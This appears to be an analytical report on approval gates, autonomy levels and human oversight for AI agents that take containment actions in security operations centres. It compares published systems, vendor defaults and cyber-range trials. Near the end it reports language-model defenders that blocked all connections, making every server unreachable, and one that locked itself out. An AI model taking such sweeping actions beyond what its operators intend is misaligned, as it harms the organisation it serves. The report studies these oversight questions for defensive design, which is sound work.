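Agentra's published algorithm runs a plan's actions one at a time and stops at the first one it holds or refuses. Suppose a plan isolates an infected laptop and then disables the administrator account the intruder stole. If the software holds the second step, the intruder still has the account and can probably tell from the isolated laptop that someone has noticed. Scoring every action before running any would avoid this. It would also let the first analyst see the scores, which the algorithm calculates only after that analyst approves the plan.

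### Paging people as little as safety allows

Addington treats analysts' attention as scarce. For actions that the rules don't forbid, Agent-Lock picks the verdict *v* that solves

min over *v* ∈ {allow, escalate} of E[*I* | *v*],

subject to *v* = allow ⇒ (*a*, *S*) ∈ *L*_safe.

*I* is the inconvenience of an interruption, which Addington estimates from how disruptive the action is, whom it affects and when it happens. *S* is the current state of the organisation, and *L*_safe is the set of actions that are safe in a given state. The gate can't allow an unsafe action to avoid paging someone, however inconvenient the page would be.

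If paging someone always costs more than not paging, the solution is to allow every safe action and escalate the rest. The number of pages then depends on how the organisation defines "safe", not on the estimated cost. Addington also introduces a risk score, but the formula doesn't use it.

Addington is more specific in words, explaining that the gate should avoid paging people about low-risk actions that stay within budget, rely on trusted evidence and happen during approved windows. The last condition is a poor fit for containment because attacks can happen at any time. Without an exception, the gate would page someone about many low-risk responses to real attacks.

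### Three actions compared

Blocking one outside address is usually the mildest of the three actions, since deleting the firewall rule restores the connection. But one address may serve thousands of websites, or belong to the software update server in Addington's earlier example. A mistaken block on that server could last for weeks because nobody would notice the missing updates. A sensible rule would let the system block an address without human approval only if no business service uses that address, and would give the block an expiry date.

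Isolating one laptop disrupts one employee, who will probably complain. Microsoft keeps an isolated device connected to the security services needed for investigation and repair, and staff can release it at any time. Isolation is reasonable to automate if the evidence is strong and the number of machines is capped.

Disabling an administrator's account is the hardest case. If an intruder controls the account, disabling it is urgent because it gives access to so many systems. If the diagnosis is wrong, disabling it could stop scheduled jobs that use the account or lock out the person who would have reversed the planner's other mistakes. Re-enabling the account requires another person with enough authority who can still log in. This action should usually require approval from a second administrator.

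### Temporary and partial restrictions

A milder action can often limit an attack while a person decides whether to take a stronger one. In Microsoft's Defender products, "disable user" suspends an account. "Contain user" leaves it active but temporarily limits what it can do on devices that Defender protects, including logging in, opening files and connecting to other machines. The system could contain the stolen administrator's account immediately and ask a person whether to disable it. Containment alone wouldn't end the threat, because the intruder could still use the account on unprotected machines.

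Other software can undo either kind of restriction. Microsoft warns that some organisations run scripts to make sure every current employee has an active account. Such a script could re-enable a disabled account during an attack.

Time limits reduce the harm of mistakes that nobody notices. Check Point's *Isolate potentially Infected Endpoint Security device (enforced by Endpoint)* sets automatic isolation to last one day by default. But the limit also ends correct isolations. An infected laptop isolated on Friday evening could reconnect on Saturday evening, while the office is empty. When the evidence is strong, it would be safer to page someone before the limit expires and extend the isolation if nobody answers.

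Cisco limits the number of automatic isolations in any 24-hour period to guard against false alarms. With a limit of ten, a faulty detector could take only ten computers offline. But if ransomware reached 50 computers, the same limit would leave 40 connected. The system should therefore page someone urgently when it reaches the limit, because the cause could be either a faulty detector or a large attack.

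If an action is reversible, the system can also act first and ask for approval afterwards. It could isolate the laptop for an hour and ask an analyst whether to continue. If the analyst took 40 minutes to answer, a mistaken isolation would make the employee lose 40 minutes of work, but waiting for approval would have given a real attacker the same 40 minutes. This approach doesn't suit wiping a laptop, which can't be undone, or isolating a domain controller, where even a few minutes of isolation can stop everyone from logging in.

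### What approval adds, and when it becomes routine

A person can catch errors that no rule covers. An analyst might recognise that the machine to be isolated is the company's web proxy, or know that a colleague is testing new software on the "infected" laptop. Approval also makes a particular person responsible for the decision.

Addington objects that if a person reviews every decision, the agent is "merely a recommender system" and loses its speed advantage. The security company SentinelOne argued in its August 2026 announcement of automated response features that people respond more slowly at night and at weekends, but attacks don't slow down. SentinelOne sells these features, but its argument is sound.

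Addington offers another way to assign responsibility. After a mistake, the organisation can use Agent-Lock's log to review whether the policy was right. The people who wrote and approved the policy can answer for it even if they didn't approve each action. This works best when a bad rule caused the mistake. If the asset registry was wrong, the log would show that the gate followed the policy, but someone would still have to find out who was responsible for the incorrect record.

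Approval also becomes less useful when the answer is nearly always the same. If 99% of a planner's proposals are correct, an analyst who approves everything unread will be right 99% of the time. About two of every 200 proposals would be wrong, and the analyst would have little reason to expect either mistake. A supervisor who rechecked 20 of the 200 at random would have only a 19% chance of seeing at least one.

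A planner that responds to too many harmless events creates the opposite habit, in which analysts refuse almost every proposal. In the earlier example, static playbooks produced about 240 needless responses and 6 correct ones from 1,000 events. If a planner did the same and each proposal took three minutes to review, analysts would spend more than 12 hours on reviews and learn to refuse so often that they would reject some of the six correct responses. Human approval can therefore stop an inaccurate planner's harmful actions but still leave real threats unanswered.

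In the published algorithm, the gate sends the analyst only the proposed action. If the planner put the proxy's address in Agent-Lock's form by mistake, the form would look just as convincing as a correct one. The gate has already looked up the machine in the asset registry, so it could add the machine's name, owner and tier to the message. It could also include the original log entry and the rule that triggered the escalation.

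Neither design covers what happens if the analyst doesn't answer. Agentra waits for a decision, and Agent-Lock moves on to the next log entry after paging someone. An unanswered page therefore leaves the attack running. A second contact and a temporary restriction would help, if the restriction were safe for that target.

None of the evaluations or product documents discussed here measures how well analysts decide whether to approve containment actions. Patel and colleagues simulated the approval and left studying the burden on analysts to future work. Addington proposes measuring the escalation burden but reports no results. In the earlier exercise by Nyberg and colleagues, people handled false alarms better than automated defenders did, but they were making their own decisions, not reviewing a planner's.

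A SOC could measure overreliance by occasionally giving analysts proposals it knows are wrong and using software to block those actions. If an analyst approved 8 of 20, that would be much clearer evidence of overreliance than a small recheck could provide. The test would also need correct proposals, because an analyst who refused everything would catch all 20 errors. Timing the reviews would show whether more careful review was delaying containment.

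### Granting authority and taking it back

Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix is practitioner guidance for deciding how much authority to give an AI agent. It hasn't been tested as a way to reduce harmful actions, and its value is mainly in making decisions explicit. In a summary published by the training organisation SANS, Zeltser divides an agent's actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. Each kind gets one of five levels of autonomy:

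| Level | Who acts |
|---|---|
| Manual | A person does all the work |
| Advisory | The AI recommends, and a person acts |
| Supervised | The AI acts after a person approves |
| Conditional | The AI acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions |
| Independent | The AI acts, and a person audits it afterwards |

An agent that removes phishing emails might read mailboxes on its own but need approval to delete a message permanently. If it instead moved messages to a quarantine they could be restored from, it could handle routine removals without approval.

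The five kinds of action are too coarse to set authority by themselves. Blocking an address, isolating a laptop and disabling an administrator's account all count as "writing", because the agent can reverse them in the system where it made the change. The limits attached to each grant have to distinguish them. In Zeltser's example, the agent's authority to isolate computers starts at Supervised. After three months of accurate isolations, that authority could move to Conditional for high-confidence detections, with a limit of five workstations per incident.

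Zeltser's test for letting an agent act alone is whether someone can undo a mistake before the damage spreads. The test doesn't account for the damage done by waiting. Killing a process destroys the contents of its memory, which may be useful evidence, so the test is a reason for the agent to ask first. But if the process is encrypting the company's files, the files lost while the agent waits for an answer could be worth far more than the evidence.

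Authority in the matrix also has an expiry date, after which any level above Supervised drops to Supervised until the responsible person renews it. This prevents an organisation from forgetting what it has allowed, but it could also leave urgent isolations waiting for approval overnight. Setting the expiry to fall during working hours, with a warning beforehand, would reduce that risk.

Certain events reopen the decision earlier, such as a significant change to the model or a set number of mistakes. Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. Those two mistakes would be 10% of 20 removals but 0.01% of 20,000, so an organisation should consider the error rate as well as the count.

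The same problem affects decisions to give an agent more authority. If an agent made 30 isolations in a quarter without a mistake, and the cases were independent, its true error rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 isolations without a mistake. Both figures assume that someone checked each isolation properly. If analysts approved proposals without reading them and nobody complained, the agent could be given more authority despite mistakes that nobody had noticed.

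### What current products let organisations set

Companies recommend different starting points. Microsoft recommends full automation for device groups and advises against exempting devices or accounts, although it allows both. Its "Semi" setting is easy to misunderstand because automatic attack disruption can still act without approval. Only groups set to "no automated response" are exempt from attack disruption. Check Point also recommends leaving approval switched off for its automatic isolation.

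CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* describes the opposite approach, in which the company's AI analyst, Charlotte AI, takes no automated response actions by default. Customers choose which actions can run without approval. SentinelOne's August announcement also describes controls that let security teams decide where Purple AI can act without approval, but gives no default thresholds. The company expected to release the new workflow features later that quarter.

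Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* requires customers to opt in to its AI agents. A playbook can start an AI investigation, pause until it finishes and use the results in later steps. According to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, fixed playbooks keep high-impact actions under analysts' control, but Google's announcement gave no detailed criteria for when containment needs approval.

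Part of the difference between Microsoft and CrowdStrike may come from what they are automating. Microsoft describes attack disruption as a set of specialised detectors that trigger particular actions. It first tests each detector without letting it act, then releases it gradually. It uses small language models among other methods, but doesn't describe one as planning the response. CrowdStrike's customers can build agents for many different tasks, so the agents' errors are harder to predict and a cautious default makes more sense.

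The companies' performance figures aren't enough to decide how much authority to give their tools. Microsoft claims 99% precision for containment actions, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks its detectors missed or how much disruption their mistakes caused. CrowdStrike claims that Charlotte AI's triage decisions match those of its own experts more than 98% of the time, but if only 1% of alerts were real, a tool that dismissed every alert would match perfect experts 99% of the time. SentinelOne reports that Purple AI performs more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, which measures volume, not accuracy.

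## What the layers cost in missed threats and delay

Grounding and control layers can also cause missed attacks, which precision does not measure. People often call this a loss of "detection", a word that can cover three different losses.

### Unnoticed, unanswered and blocked

| Loss | In the workstation example | Where a test measured it | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed threat | The EDR software raises no alert | CyberLLM's detection test | Share of 47 planted vulnerabilities |
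| Unanswered threat | The planner reads the alert but proposes nothing relevant | Agentra | Share of 58 malicious events, all labelled as attacks |
| Correct action blocked or delayed | The planner proposes isolation, and a gate refuses it or makes it wait | Agent-Lock (blocked), the February 2026 lookahead method (delayed) | Share of valid actions refused, or number of needless feedback requests |

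CyberLLM found 70% of the planted vulnerabilities with a language model's help, Agentra's M4 pair responded to 100% of the attacks, and Agent-Lock refused 6% of valid actions. These percentages can't be used to rank the systems because they measure different things. CyberLLM had to find unmarked flaws in source code. Agentra received each attack already labeled, so it couldn't overlook one in the same way. Agent-Lock's refusal rate comes from 20 cases with clear malware signatures, so it is weak evidence of how often the system would refuse valid actions during ambiguous attacks.

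Losses also compound when components work in sequence. Suppose the detectors catch 90% of attacks, the planner finds a relevant response to 90% of those, and the gate lets 94% of the correct actions through. The organisation then responds correctly to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.94, or 76%, of attacks. Removing the gate would raise this only to 81%, so improving the detectors or the planner could help more than loosening the rules.

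Some measurements combine several losses. For example, when Barnes reports an episode without containment, the model may have missed the attack, or detected it and chosen not to act.

### Attacks answered with and without Agentra's layers

Patel and colleagues published counts for a planner working alone and for the same planner with every layer added, so the two can be compared directly. The last two columns compare the full system with the static playbooks, which responded to 32 attacks and 15 harmless events.

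| Pair | Attacks answered, planner alone | Attacks answered, full system | Change in attacks answered | Change in false responses | Attacks answered, compared with playbooks | False responses, compared with playbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 29 | 52 | +23 | +6 | +20 | −1 |
| M2 | 32 | 38 | +6 | −7 | +6 | −5 |
| M3 | 23 | 32 | +9 | +2 | 0 | −3 |
| M4 | 52 | 58 | +6 | −2 | +26 | +12 |
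| M5 | 53 | 33 | −20 | −16 | +1 | −7 |

In four of the five pairs, the system responded to more attacks with the layers than without them. In M2 and M4 it also responded to fewer harmless events, so adding filters does not always lower response recall. It did in M5, where the system responded to 20 fewer attacks and 16 fewer harmless events. Each pair ran only once, so a change of six events could be partly chance, but the drop of 20 attacks in M5 is too large to dismiss as chance.

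These totals hide a conflict between the layers, which appears when the change in attacks answered is split by step:

| Pair | Validator added | Screened threat intelligence added | Asset graph added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | −2 | +21 | +4 | +23 |
| M2 | −15 | +19 | +2 | +6 |
| M3 | −3 | +18 | −6 | +9 |
| M4 | 0 | +4 | +2 | +6 |
| M5 | −45 | +28 | −3 | −20 |

The validator never increased the number of attacks answered, and in M2 and M5 it reduced the number sharply. The threat intelligence step increased the number in every pair. A SOC that already gives its planner good threat intelligence might therefore answer fewer attacks if it adds a validator. Patel and colleagues didn't test this, because they always added the validator first.

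Some of the gains may also come from the scoring, because the threat intelligence step included the citation check. A plan to isolate the right computer could count as a missed attack before that step and as a response afterward, once its citation was corrected. This scoring effect can't explain why M5 responded to fewer attacks at the end than at the start, since better citations should have raised its score.

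*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* also found a benefit from retrieval, though a smaller one. Removing retrieval raised the share of failed recoveries from 3.0% to 4.1%, and from 3.6% to 5.9% on the malware dataset.

The layers' effect looks different when the full system is compared with static playbooks instead of with the planner alone. M3's planner alone answered nine fewer attacks than the playbooks, and adding the layers only made up that loss. M5's full system compares poorly with its planner alone, but it answered one more attack than the playbooks and seven fewer harmless events.

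An organisation deciding whether to constrain a planner it already uses should compare the full system with the planner alone. One deciding whether to replace its playbooks should compare the full system with the baseline playbooks, and preferably also with its own, because a SOC with a larger library would start from a higher number than the baseline's.

### When a stricter gate pays

In Addington's test, Agent-Lock reduced the rate of correct actions by 4 percentage points and cut the violation rate on harmless anomalies from 14% to zero. Readers can use these figures to estimate when the gate is worth having.

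Suppose that these rates held for 1,000 cases, of which 50 were real attacks. The gate would cost 2 correct containments (4% of 50) and prevent 133 wrongful actions (14% of 950). It would therefore pay unless a lost containment cost more than 66.5 times as much as a wrongful action. If *p* is the share of cases that are real attacks, the break-even ratio is

0.14(1 − *p*) / 0.04*p* = 3.5(1 − *p*)/*p*.

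| Real attacks per 1,000 cases | Containments lost | Wrongful actions prevented | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 138.6 | 346.5 |
| 50 | 2 | 133 | 66.5 |
| 200 | 8 | 112 | 14 |
| 500 | 20 | 70 | 3.5 |

The same gate is far easier to justify in a SOC where real attacks are rare than in one where another tool has already removed most of the false alarms. The case for a strict gate would also weaken if the detector in front of it improved over time.

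This is only an illustration, since it applies rates from a small synthetic test to an invented workload. The four-point loss is four runs in 100, and a single case failing all five of its runs would have produced a larger one. The harmless anomalies were unusual events, such as network scans, to which a planner might overreact. It would probably overreact less often to everyday alerts. If an unguarded planner acted wrongly on 1% of harmless cases instead of 14%, the ratio for 50 attacks would fall from 66.5 to 4.75. If the gate also reduced correct actions by 10 points instead of 4, the ratio would be 1.9.

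Whether 66.5 is a high threshold depends on the action. Wrongly isolating one laptop for an hour loses about an hour of work. If a refused containment let ransomware disable 100 laptops for an eight-hour day, 800 hours would be lost, and the gate would do more harm than good. Wrongly cutting off the web proxy for an hour in an office of 500 people could lose 500 hours. A refused containment would then have to lose more than 33,000 hours for the gate to do more harm than good. An organisation should therefore do this calculation separately for each kind of action and target.

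A refusal also doesn't always mean that the attack succeeds, because the planner may find another way to contain the threat.

### Delay and the attacker's speed

Some layers take far longer than others. The right-hand column compares each delay with the 29-minute average breakout time that CrowdStrike reported for 2025.

| Step | Time | Share of 29 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Lock's rule checks | 54 milliseconds | 0.003% |
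| One GPT-4 call in the same system | 2–5 seconds | 0.1–0.3% |
| Agentra's full M4 system, per event | About 40 seconds | 2.3% |
| Time limit for review in Agentra's M5 pair | 600 seconds | 34% |

The rule checks add almost no delay, although Addington's average probably leaves out the untested reachability rule. Most of Agentra's 40 seconds goes to the exchange between planner and validator. Patel and colleagues describe that figure as suitable for working through a batch of alerts and don't promise real-time response. The 40 seconds excludes the time a real analyst would need to approve the plan.

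Forty seconds is short compared with the average breakout time but longer than the fastest CrowdStrike reported, 27 seconds. The delay grows when alerts arrive together. If a phishing campaign triggered 50 alerts at once and one copy of the system handled them in order, the last would wait about 33 minutes. Running several copies or sorting the alerts by urgency would shorten the wait. In M5, delay caused missed attacks when reviews reached the 600-second limit.

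Lookahead takes more computation because the model must simulate the rest of the recovery. Under the algorithm in the 2025 paper, a decision with six actions remaining takes about 102 model calls. Three generate the candidate actions. The model then simulates three recoveries for each candidate, and each simulation takes 11 calls, six to predict the state and five to choose the next action. Running the simulations on several graphics processors at once keeps the time nearly constant as the number of candidates grows. But the calls within each simulation must run in order, because each depends on the one before.

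The researchers ran only three simulations per candidate to keep planning time reasonable on their hardware, and they expect more simulations to reduce hallucinations further. Faster hardware could therefore make decisions either quicker or more reliable. The February 2026 method also waits for feedback, sometimes unnecessarily, but Hammar and colleagues don't report how long this delays containment.

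Other measurements of attackers also show that defenders have minutes or hours to respond. Patel and colleagues cite figures from Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 1.2 hours. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, by Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two undefended test networks. It captured its first target after 29 minutes on the network of 6 machines and after 22 minutes on the network of 30.

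All these times start when the intruder gets in or begins the attack, which may be long before the first alert. If the alert came 25 minutes into a 29-minute breakout, Agentra's 40 seconds would take up a sixth of the remaining four minutes.

### Trials on running networks

A cyber range is a network of real or virtual machines built for practising attack and defence. It can measure both the damage an attacker does and the disruption a defender causes, which a test on written plans can only estimate. But not everything called a cyber range can do this. Wang and colleagues use the term for SecRespond's disk copies, although a model can't contain an attack in them.

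Nyberg and colleagues came closest to measuring both kinds of loss. They scored attack damage and disruption separately across 134 two-hour episodes. Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for how much its confidentiality, integrity and availability mattered. Every 30 seconds, a compromised machine added its confidentiality and integrity ratings to the attack loss. A machine that the defender had shut down added its availability rating to the disruption loss, and an isolated machine added half its availability rating.

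For the payroll server, with ratings of 2, 5 and 5, the penalty was 7 points per step for a compromise, 5 for a shutdown and 2.5 for isolation. If isolation fully protected the server and nothing else were at stake, isolating it would reduce the expected penalty whenever the chance of compromise was above 36%. For a shutdown, the chance would have to be above 71%.

The guided attacker took the fastest route to the payroll server, while the exploratory one chose machines more randomly and could use more techniques. The table gives average losses with simulated employees at work. The break-even columns, calculated from those averages, give the factor by which attack losses would have to be multiplied for acting to do as well as doing nothing. A factor below 1 means acting already did better than doing nothing.

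| Defender | Guided: attack loss | Guided: disruption loss | Guided: break-even | Exploratory: attack loss | Exploratory: disruption loss | Exploratory: break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | – | 10,875 | 0 | – |
| Handwritten rules | 1,479 | 8,046 | 5.7 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 1.1 |
| Learned policy | 1,435 | 11,770 | 8.1 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 1.4 |
| Learned policy, trained with sensor errors | 1,655 | 4,157 | 3.4 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 0.7 |
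| People | 2,141 | 815 | 1.1 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 0.1 |

Against the guided attacker, doing nothing led to a slightly smaller total loss than even the human defence, though only three people faced that attacker and the difference is well within the variation between them. Against the exploratory attacker, two people reduced the total loss by almost three quarters compared with doing nothing. The best automated defender, a policy trained with false and missing alerts, also did better than doing nothing there. Whether a defender should act therefore depended heavily on what the attacker was going to do, which a SOC doesn't know in advance.

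Nyberg and colleagues estimate that attack losses would need to be roughly 30% higher for any automated defender to be worthwhile against the guided attacker. Their averages without simulated employees roughly support this, since losses would need to be 1.25 times as high for the best defender. With simulated employees at work, losses would need to be 3.4 times as high, so ordinary activity made automated defence much harder to justify.

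False alarms also seem to have weakened the defence. When employees were present, the handwritten rules caused more disruption in defending against the guided attacker, rising from 3,790 to 8,046, and the attack loss also rose, from 931 to 1,479. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker gained time while the defender dealt with false alerts. This is plausible, since the defender could take only one action every 30 seconds. A layer that removed needless actions might therefore let a planner respond to real attacks sooner, so limiting disruption and stopping attacks need not always conflict.

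The attack loss doesn't show why a defence failed. Nyberg and colleagues didn't estimate how often the sensors missed an attack. A technical mistake also hid attempts to connect to other parts of the network, and the attacker's first machine had no sensor. Some commands never ran because a queue was full, but the software treated them as successful.

A containment action can hide a threat from the defender. In an early version of the experiment, isolating a machine also cut its connection to the monitoring servers, so the defender stopped receiving alerts from it. The researchers had to change the action to let monitoring traffic through.

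Unlike Nyberg and colleagues, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested language models as defenders and gave them live controls, including firewall rules, password changes and isolation. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on an organisation's own hardware. The researchers counted how many flags, or marked targets, the attacker captured in an hour.

On the 30-machine network, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags with no defender and none when either model defended every machine. The defenders stopped the attacker by blocking connections by default, which also made every server unreachable. Measured only by flags captured, this is a perfect defence, but in a working company it would be a complete outage.

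The defence percentages can also overstate a defender's effect. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit a defender with preventing 33% of captures, although it guarded only a database server that the attacker never reached. The attacker took 20 flags, the same number as without a defender, and the 33% is the ten flags it had failed to find anyway.

Larger exercises by the same researchers showed that noticing an attack quickly doesn't guarantee stopping it. In a simulated company network, alias2-mini noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did. But it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker compromised 45% fewer machines. Both defenders had a 30-minute head start, which a SOC facing a surprise attack wouldn't get.

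These trials compare defenders with one another or with no defence. None runs the same language-model planner with and without a gate while measuring both outages and successful attacks. Patel and colleagues propose a cyber-range test of Agentra that would measure response time, the actual harm its actions cause and the burden on analysts.
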